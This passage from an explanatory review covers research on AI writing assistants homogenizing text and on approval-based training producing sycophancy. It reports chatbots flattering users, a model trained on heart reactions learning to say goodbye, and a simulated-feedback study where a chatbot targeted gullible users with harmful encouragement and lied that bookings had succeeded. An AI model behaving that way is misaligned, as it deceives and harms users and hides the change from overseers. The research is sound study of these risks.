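| **Average similarity of main points** | 0.154 | 0.158 | **0.166** |
| Different main points, as a share of all | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Different five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the feedback-trained model were about 8% more similar to one another than those written alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The base model had no significant effect on similarity, although it supplied slightly more of the text. The phrase "keep up with the news", which echoes one of the essay questions, appeared six times in the essays written alone and 14 times in those written with the feedback-trained model.

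Writers accepted suggestions from both models about equally often, so a company that compared the two acceptance rates would have had no reason to think that one model was making essays more alike.

Padmakumar and He traced the effect to the suggestions. The five continuations on each list resembled one another more when they came from the feedback-trained model, with an average similarity of 0.20 compared with 0.11 for the other model. The phrases that people typed themselves were as varied as those of people writing alone. This result may be compatible with Bhat and colleagues' finding that suggestions influence the topics people write about in their own words, because repeated phrases are a poor measure of such influence. When Padmakumar and He looked at main points, they could compare writers' own contributions only between the two models, so they would have missed an influence common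 to both. Their writers also asked for suggestions, whereas Bhat and colleagues' assistant interrupted people with them.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also learned from example answers. Ten essays per topic in each condition is a small sample, and the effect varied between topics. The test of average similarity may overstate the certainty of the result, because it treats the essays' scores as independent even though each pair of essays counts toward two scores. The researchers warn that students and second-language writers might use suggestions differently. Both models are several generations old, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a model trained on human feedback can make different people's writing more alike.

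### Other reasons models sound the same

Companies train their base models on much of the same web text, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives this overlap, along with similar training methods, as a likely reason that different models give similar answers. The overlap may determine whether preference training makes different models more alike, though it can't explain why a single model becomes less diverse after that training. Suppose two companies' base models both split 60/40 in favor of the same opening. If preference training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, both models move to 69/31, and their users' notes become more similar. If the models began with opposite favorites, the same training would push them further apart.

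Decoding, the way a program selects words from the model's probabilities, also affects how varied the writing is. One setting, temperature, controls how random the selection is. For a single choice between two texts, a temperature of two would take the square root of each probability and turn 69/31 back into 60/40. But language models choose one word at a time, and a higher temperature also makes bad words more likely. Wenger and Kenett found that raising it made answers more varied but soon produced gibberish.

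Prompts can make answers uniform as well. Most chatbots place each request inside a fixed template, and Karouzos and colleagues cite research that attributes some of the loss of diversity to those templates. Rewording a request can bring back some variety, so training hasn't removed all of it. But changing the prompt doesn't always make different models' answers less alike. In *IDEAFix* (2026), certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, yet models from different companies still produced a similar range of ideas, with a heavy emphasis on digital technology.

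### Useful variety

A base model's answers vary partly because some of them are wrong or incoherent, so less diversity is not always a loss. Karouzos and colleagues separated the elimination of errors from the narrowing of correct answers by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the lost diversity came from narrowing and the rest from eliminating errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% came from narrowing. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the finding that preference-trained models retain more diversity among high-quality answers.

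Further training does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied text than the human writing they are supposed to match, and that training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

A model can offer more useful variety and still make people's writing more uniform. Suppose ten people each ask for a thank-you note. A base model writes ten different drafts, but only three are usable, so seven people write their own and all ten notes differ. A preference-trained model writes ten usable drafts in five versions, and everyone accepts theirs. The number of usable versions rises from three to five, but the number of different notes falls from ten to five. Better suggestions can reduce variety just because fewer people reject them. Higher acceptance doesn't explain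 Padmakumar and He's result, though, because their writers accepted suggestions from both models at nearly the same rate.

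## Whether acceptance rewards agreement and flattery

An assistant that agrees with a writer may be flattering them, or it may just be predicting what they will write next. Suppose someone types "School uniforms are a good idea because" and the assistant suggests "they hide differences in family income." The writer has already taken a side, so a suggestion that argued against uniforms would be a bad prediction. But if the same person finishes a weak essay and asks whether it is convincing, replying "You make a compelling case" is sycophancy, because it pleases the writer instead of giving them useful advice.

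*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By that standard, an inline suggestion that matches the writer's opinion is usually not sycophantic, even though agreement is a common reason for accepting one. A suggestion that builds on the writer's factual mistake is harder to classify, since it may correctly predict the next words and still make the text less accurate. No published study seems to have measured how often people accept such suggestions.

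An assistant that comments on a draft or answers questions in chat can win approval by agreeing with the user or by praising them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes praise from agreement, where a model repeats a user's claim although it would otherwise have given a different answer. An assistant needs some knowledge of what the user thinks in order to agree, but it can give praise without it. Because praise can be deserved, a rubric in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) compares the strength of the praise with the quality of what the user contributed.

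Researchers have studied agreement and flattery in chatbots rewarded for high ratings, emoji reactions or simulated approval. None of this evidence comes from a prose assistant trained on accepted suggestions.

### Agreement in feedback and in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. They repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem," and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments became more positive. The chatbots praised the same text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it.

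To find out whether human raters encourage this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

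Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal, while α is the feature's weight. If the answers are equal on every feature, the probability is 50%. A single feature with a weight of 0.24 raises it to 56%, about the largest effect of any feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but people also preferred truthful answers.

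Agreement was only one of several things that raters rewarded, so training on their choices had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. The chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's wrong answer. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, its feedback on arguments became more biased toward what users wanted to hear. Some of this bias existed before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

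The reward model also seemed to penalize blunt corrections more than disagreement. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later checked whether raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong. In three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, an AI grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user's claims. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

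| Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly more overall, often because the user was right. This weakens the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena's visitors also favored agreement with moral claims that the grader considered invalid, by 23 percentage points. The annotators in five countries leaned slightly against such agreement. The visitors were closer to the position of a writer accepting a suggestion, because they were judging answers to their own questions.

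### Meta's training on Love reactions

Meta has published the most detailed account of training a chatbot on its users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. People use it on only about one answer in 1,000, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

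The engineers collected a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label for whether the user had reacted with a heart. They included extra answers with hearts, so that these made up 10% of the data, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. In pairs where only one answer had received a heart, the model scored that answer higher 85% of the time.

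They then tested whether those scores could predict how users would respond to a new version of the chatbot. For each of ten past versions, they compared the average score on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. None of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the result showed that the reward model was good for monitoring new versions, but not that it would be safe to train on.

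To test hearts as a training target, the engineers trained three versions of a larger model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each measured by a separate reward model, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the best, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The table converts the heart rates to approximate counts.

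| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, while helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. The helpfulness percentages are hard to interpret because this kind of reward model has no natural zero. If the scores are the reward model's raw output, then under the standard formula the larger gap of 0.25 means a 56% chance that raters would prefer an answer from the version trained without hearts. This loss is noticeable but smaller than "16%" suggests.

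The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. The heaviest weight also led the model to end conversations for no reason. People often use a heart to close a chat, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

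The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, both within the margin of error for the increases in hearts from live users. But hearts measured warmth better than help, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The study by Han and colleagues is strong evidence that rewarding approval changes tone, but it doesn't show an increase in false agreement, because they did not test whether the model agreed with users more.

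### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and concluded within days that the new version was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

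The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. It had also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no experiment that separated the causes, so the share due to the ratings is unknown.

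Testing a writing assistant before release matters as much as training it. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. A company that released writing models whenever acceptance rates rose could make the same mistake.

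### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model would go if some users rewarded bad behavior, which neither company's account shows. They simulated the users because an experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. A language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained a chatbot on the clearest successes and failures, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Their training method needs only a good or bad label on each answer, with no comparison between two answers, and a log of accepted and rejected suggestions has the same form.

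In one task, simulated users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree with even extreme views. In another, simulated users talked about harmful urges as they might to a therapist. They approved of answers that encouraged those urges, and the chatbot learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy task respond this way, and gave them background details suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not differ from the original model's, so a company that looked only at averages would have missed the change.

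Filtering the training data helped with some tasks but could make the harmful behavior subtler. One chatbot learned to falsely tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they disliked hearing about the errors. When another model removed harmful examples from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but started talking people out of booking.

These results show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. A writing assistant might similarly learn to praise only the writers who seem to need reassurance. The experiment makes this plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

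### How people rate flattering answers

People often rate sycophantic answers highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people read or received AI advice about personal conflicts. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed figures for two of the experiments. People rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use that AI again. They were no less likely to describe it as objective or fair.

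But the other chatbot in the experiment with live conversations was unusually harsh, because the researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may therefore reflect users' dislike of being condemned, and a neutral answer might have done better.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal issue with three unlabeled chatbots, one that supported their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the supportive chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one valued its objective advice.

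People seem to want less flattery when they have a decision to make. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the other version was 59 points more likely. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, rewarding approval would push a blunt assistant toward flattery, but not to the extreme.

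In the most relevant test for writing, people revised drafts after getting feedback from chatbots with different personas. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that people who received objective feedback revised more, adding an average of 14.7 words, compared with 8.8 for the most sycophantic persona and 6.7 for a milder one. Their writing improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.24 for the most sycophantic persona. But the personas made no significant difference to the quality of the final drafts once the analysis accounted for the writing task and the quality of the first drafts. A study that followed writers over many drafts could more easily detect lasting harm.

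### Whether long-term satisfaction solves the problem

One reply to these concerns is that users tire of flattery, so a company that wants to keep them will avoid it. OpenAI took roughly this position in its first statement about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The episode offers some support for this reply, because OpenAI withdrew the update only a few days after its full release, even though early users had liked it.

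Meta's data suggest the opposite. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, meaning that people returned to the chatbot. People whose share of hearted answers was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who were going to return anyway may give more hearts. Still, it gives no sign that rewarding retention would discourage a cheerful tone.

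Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, including a group that had no chatbot. People who discussed personal topics with a sycophantic chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people who used a neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood. Three weeks is long enough to rule out the idea that flattery quickly becomes annoying, but it may be too short for people to discover that advice was bad.

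Writing might be different because other people read it. A student whose assistant praised a weak essay will eventually get a grade, and an applicant may get a rejection. But companies could learn from those outcomes only if users reported them, since acceptance logs record only the user's choice, made long before. Many emails never have a clear outcome to report.

### Blandness and flattery from the same signal

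An assistant rewarded for approval could become either bland or sycophantic, depending on how much it knows about the user. The trade-off between generic wording and each writer's own style applies to opinions too. If users are split over a plan to ban cars from a town center, an assistant that can't tell which side a user is on may get the most approval by suggesting "There are good arguments on both sides," while one that can guess may get more by agreeing with the user.

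Williams and colleagues draw a similar contrast between feedback from paid raters and feedback from users. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on average. Users reveal much more about themselves in their messages, so the model can learn a different approach for each kind of person.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a profile of the user affects agreement in 14 existing models, without training them for approval. The models answered questions from fictional users that called for some disagreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A personalized writing assistant that learned from acceptances would combine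 this tendency with a reward for it, but any claim about the result is an inference.

An assistant can praise writers without having a profile of them. "This is a strong draft" will please most writers whatever they believe, and it would fit almost any draft, so it can be both bland and sycophantic. Rewarding approval measurably increased stock phrases in Meta's chatbot, which sent more people the same kind of affectionate goodbye as the weight on heart reactions rose.

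Neutral suggestions would make people's texts more alike, while suggestions that echo each writer's opinion would help preserve differences of opinion, even if the phrasing converged. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in people's decisions. Compared with no chatbot, talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was biased toward what each person already favored. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less.

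## How much more alike texts become when AI drafts or rewrites them

A writer who accepts an AI draft or rewrite takes on a whole text, including its tone, sentence lengths and punctuation, whereas one who accepts a suggested phrase adds only a few words and composes the rest. Unlike autocomplete, a rewrite can also replace wording the writer had already chosen.

People seem to ask for rewrites more often than for drafts. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students reported how they drafted 129 proposals. They used AI for 59 of them, 39 times to improve the writing and eight times to generate some or all of it.

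None of the research on drafts and rewrites tested an assistant known to have learned from accepted suggestions. Most of the experiments also didn't involve a writer who could reject the model's changes. In those, researchers sent finished texts to a model and analyzed the rewrites, so they measured how an accepted rewrite changes a text, but not how many rewrites people would accept.

### Rewriting and the spread of styles

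*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on rewriting, covering seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. In one experiment, the researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. The requests were neutral, such as to rephrase a text or improve its grammar.

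The researchers scored the complexity of each text by averaging five measures. Four are about vocabulary, including the type-token ratio and the number of words used only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores across texts. The table shows how rewriting changed this variance.

| Model and request | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
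|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | **−50%** |
| Llama 3, improve grammar | **+23%** (not significant) | −24% |

The paper reports significant reductions in variance of 21% to 50%, although one of them works out to 18%. Variance is based on squared distances, so a 21% reduction brings the typical text only 11% closer to the average, and a 50% reduction brings it 29% closer.

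Llama's grammar corrections seem to have made the abstracts more varied. The increase wasn't significant in the main test, but it was in a second test in the same paper. Rewriting usually narrows the range of styles, but the effect depends on the model and the request.

In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen found that more recent models have a similar effect on personal stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person accounts, taken from sources such as Reddit and oral histories. All three models changed 13 stylistic features in the same direction. When asked to improve the stories, the models on average cut contractions by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, and used 67% more commas. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. One person's "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9."

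The rewrites also changed how people told their stories. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common, while words such as "because" and descriptions of actions became rarer. The narrators seemed further removed from the events and explained less about why they happened.

The differences between the stories also shrank. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features (78%), with a median reduction in variance of 26%. Variance fell on 74% of the features for Gemini and 60% for GPT-5.4. On a measure combining all the features, Claude's rewrites were 9% closer to their average than the originals were to theirs. Contractions fell most in transcribed speech and least in stories that were already fairly formal, which would make those two kinds of text more alike.

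Each story's vocabulary became about 50% more diverse on one measure, even as the stories grew more alike. A writer comparing their original with the rewrite might reasonably see the rewrite as richer.

Leaving the word "improve" out of the rewrite request made little difference. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. That request was fairly good at stopping the models from adding emotional words and longer vocabulary, but it did little to stop them from removing first-person pronouns and small grammatical words.

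### Cues to who wrote a text

If rewriting removes a person's habits, it should be harder to tell who wrote the text. Malik and Awan (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Erased You* by training programs to recognize writers from their unedited texts. They then gave the programs other texts by the same people, before and after an AI model had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism. The table shows how often a program designed to recognize writing style named the right person.

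| | Guessing at random | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs, 50 writers | 2% | 81.5% | **15%** |
| Work emails, 20 writers | 5% | 71% | **19%** |
| News articles, 25 writers | 4% | 71% | **70%** |

The results depend heavily on the kind of text. Each journalist in the news dataset covered a fixed subject, so the program could still identify them by topic. But a simpler program that counted words and short strings of letters fell from 91% to 81% accuracy on news.

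Rewriting also reduced accuracy much more than correction did. For blogs, the simpler program's accuracy fell by 38.5 percentage points after a full rewrite, compared with 5 when the model was asked only to fix grammar and spelling. For emails, the effect of grammar fixes was not significant. Even when asked to preserve the writer's voice, the model removed most of the cues that the style program relied on.

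Most of these tests used a very small model, but rewriting with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini Flash reduced the style program's accuracy by a similar amount, 52 to 61 points across blogs and emails. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every writer, but accuracy with rewritten posts leveled off at about 50% even when the program had more posts from each person.

van Nuenen used stylistic features to match each rewritten story with its original among the 300. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. The same request can therefore preserve far more of a writer's style with one model than with another.

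Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess people's age, political party, personality or moral values from their original texts, then tested the programs on rewrites. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.05 to 0.09. These losses are substantial because the programs had not been much better than chance to begin with. For the political party of members of the US Congress, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.59, with 0.49 expected by chance, so rewriting removed about 40% of the programs' advantage over guessing. For age group, it removed about 85%. The programs also became more likely to mistake Republicans for Democrats and younger speakers for older ones.

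Some cues survived rewriting. People who scored high on neuroticism used more words for negative emotions, and that link was just as strong afterwards. Some of the reported losses are also slight. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use lost statistical significance, but it fell only from 0.064 to 0.055.

According to Nature Asia (2026), AI-assisted writing could make assessments that rely on these language cues less reliable in mental healthcare and recruitment. Losing the cues could also protect people, because the same methods can support surveillance and discrimination.

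These results may not show homogenization, because the programs that identify writers and their traits were trained on unedited texts. A change that affected everyone equally could make them less accurate without making writers more alike. Retraining them on rewritten texts would show how many of the differences between writers remain. Malik and Awan also report that the rewritten texts became harder to tell apart, which is better evidence that the writers' styles had converged.

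### Changes in meaning

Rewriting seems to preserve meaning, at least as measured by semantic similarity. In Sourati and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Van Nuenen used a different model to calculate similarity and found averages of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared AI revisions with human ones and reached a different conclusion. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for anything from general improvement to minimal edits or grammar fixes only.

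The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved all the essays in roughly the same direction on a map of their meanings. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on a measure of vocabulary change, where 0 means no change. Claude Haiku changed the essays least of the three models but still averaged 0.48, and GPT-5-mini's score was nearly three times the students'.

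Asking the models for minimal edits didn't always limit the changes. They still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. In one essay, a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the student's conclusion, which no longer followed.

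A reversal like that changes very few words, so it could easily leave a similarity score almost unchanged. An essay can keep its subject and most of its points but reach a conclusion its author doesn't hold. A high similarity score is good evidence that a rewrite keeps the original's subject, but weaker evidence that it makes the same claim.

One weakness of the comparison is that the models received feedback on the argument even when asked only to correct grammar, so their instructions conflicted. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers report that the changes were larger without the feedback. A more serious limitation is that all the essays were about one topic. The map also reduces each essay's meaning to two dimensions, and the shared direction of change doesn't show how much closer together the essays ended up.

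Abdulhai and colleagues also found differences in meaning between human and AI writing in a professional setting. They examined reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a major AI conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to AI. The AI reviews averaged slightly higher scores (4.43 compared with 4.13). They were also more than twice as likely to comment on whether other researchers could reproduce the results, and less likely to comment on how clear the paper was. The conference prohibits AI reviews, but if more reviewers let AI write for them, papers will increasingly be judged by the same criteria.

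### Editing compared with generation

A rewrite starts from a person's text, so it should preserve more of that person's style than a draft AI generates from scratch. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested this in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, using about 5,000 human texts, 40,000 generated ones and 273,000 edited ones. Three models produced the edited texts from 1,000 human originals, following 31 different requests.

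The researchers measured 14 features of style, such as sentence length and lexical diversity, and trained programs to tell the three kinds of text apart. They compared these programs with a neural detector, which analyzes the text itself instead of a short list of features. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect separation.

| Texts to tell apart | 14 style features | Neural detector |
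|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited and generated | **0.98** | 0.85 |
| Human and edited | **0.80** | 0.97 |

On the 14 features, edited texts were much harder to tell apart from human writing than from generated writing. This is a good reason not to apply findings about fully generated text to people who use AI as an editor. But the neural detector could nearly always tell edited texts from human ones, so editing leaves traces that the 14 features don't capture.

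Shan and colleagues did not measure how similar the edited texts were to one another. An edited text can stay close to its original and still become more like other people's texts, so their results are consistent with the drops in variance that other researchers found.

The results from Shan and colleagues fit less well with the idea that all AI editing pushes writing toward the same style. They found that editing consistently lowered the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to grammatical words such as "the" and "of", whereas van Nuenen found a lower share of grammatical words. The two studies used different models, texts and requests, and it is unclear which difference explains the contradiction. Even within the study by Shan and colleagues, one model made the distribution of words less predictable, while the other two made it more predictable.

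### How much of the text comes from AI

When people can choose how to use an assistant, many take little or nothing from it. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Of those 55, 27 relied on it heavily and 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to generate any.

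The essays by heavy users formed a tight cluster when mapped by meaning, away from those written without AI. By a model's classification, heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without AI to stay neutral on the question. If 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of those by heavy users would be. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the other writers were, even though they said the essays were less creative and less in their own voice. Tracking only whether writers accept suggestions would miss that loss of voice.

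The increase in neutral essays fits the concern that AI makes writing bland, but it isn't clear how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let AI write their essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect of heavy use.

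People who used the model lightly, often for information or feedback, wrote essays much like those of people without AI. This suggests that access alone need not make people's writing uniform, but it doesn't prove that light use is harmless, because people chose how they used the model.

The form of the suggestion also matters. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. Seeing one made their texts more similar to it in wording, grammar and sentiment, but the increase in semantic similarity was not statistically significant. Most of the effect came from an analytical task in which the AI gave a complete answer. In a creative task, where it offered only a starting point, only similarity in sentiment rose significantly. The study compared each text with the AI's suggestion, so it doesn't directly show how similar people's texts were to one another.

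AI can make stories more alike even when people write every sentence themselves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

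| | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty, compared with no AI | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness, compared with no AI | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Increase in similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | 0.87 | 0.72 |

"Usefulness" here meant how suitable a story was for its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained the most from AI, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

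Both increases in similarity are less than one point out of 100, but they amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range that the stories written without AI covered. The result can therefore look trivial or substantial, depending on whether it is compared with the full scale or with that range.

Doshi and Hauser describe the result as a social dilemma. Each writer is better off accepting AI help because readers prefer the resulting story, but readers as a group get less variety.

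### The average effect across studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. These studies reported 61 results, often several from the same experiment, so the researchers used a method that accounts for results from the same study being related.

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the same analysis, reports that AI made people's work more alike by 0.334 standard deviations on average, a small effect by the usual standards. If similarity scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than one made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The average was stable across several checks, and missing studies with null results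 did not seem to explain it.

The effect was stronger when people proposed solutions to a defined problem than when they did very open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that writing was one of four kinds of task analyzed, with no strong evidence that the effect differed between writing, visual art and open-ended thinking. The average effect is therefore a reasonable first guess for assisted writing, but the analysis covers far more than drafts and rewrites.

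In a few studies that tested people again after they had stopped using AI, their work still seemed more alike. Studies of essays and artworks from outside the laboratory also found a small effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider both findings tentative because they rest on few studies.

The effect also differs between kinds of help, which a single average doesn't show. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, for example, only the feedback-trained model made essays significantly more alike.

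### Published writing since ChatGPT

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI, but they can't show whether writing in general has become more uniform. Sourati and colleagues looked for this trend in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,000 research abstracts. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch.

For each month *m*, they calculated the variance in complexity between texts. They then fitted this model:

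$$\text{variance}_m = b_0 + b_1\,\text{time}_m + b_2\,\text{onset}_m + b_3\,\text{post}_m + \text{error}_m.$$

The coefficient *b*₁ measures the trend before ChatGPT appeared. *Onset* switches from 0 to 1 when ChatGPT appears, so *b*₂ measures any sudden jump or drop. *Post* counts the time since then, so *b*₃ measures how much steeper or shallower the trend became.

After ChatGPT appeared, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three datasets. Research abstracts had already been growing more alike, and their variance then fell nearly three times as fast. Reddit stories had shown no clear trend before. On Patch, variance had been rising slightly, then dropped suddenly when ChatGPT appeared and continued to fall slowly.

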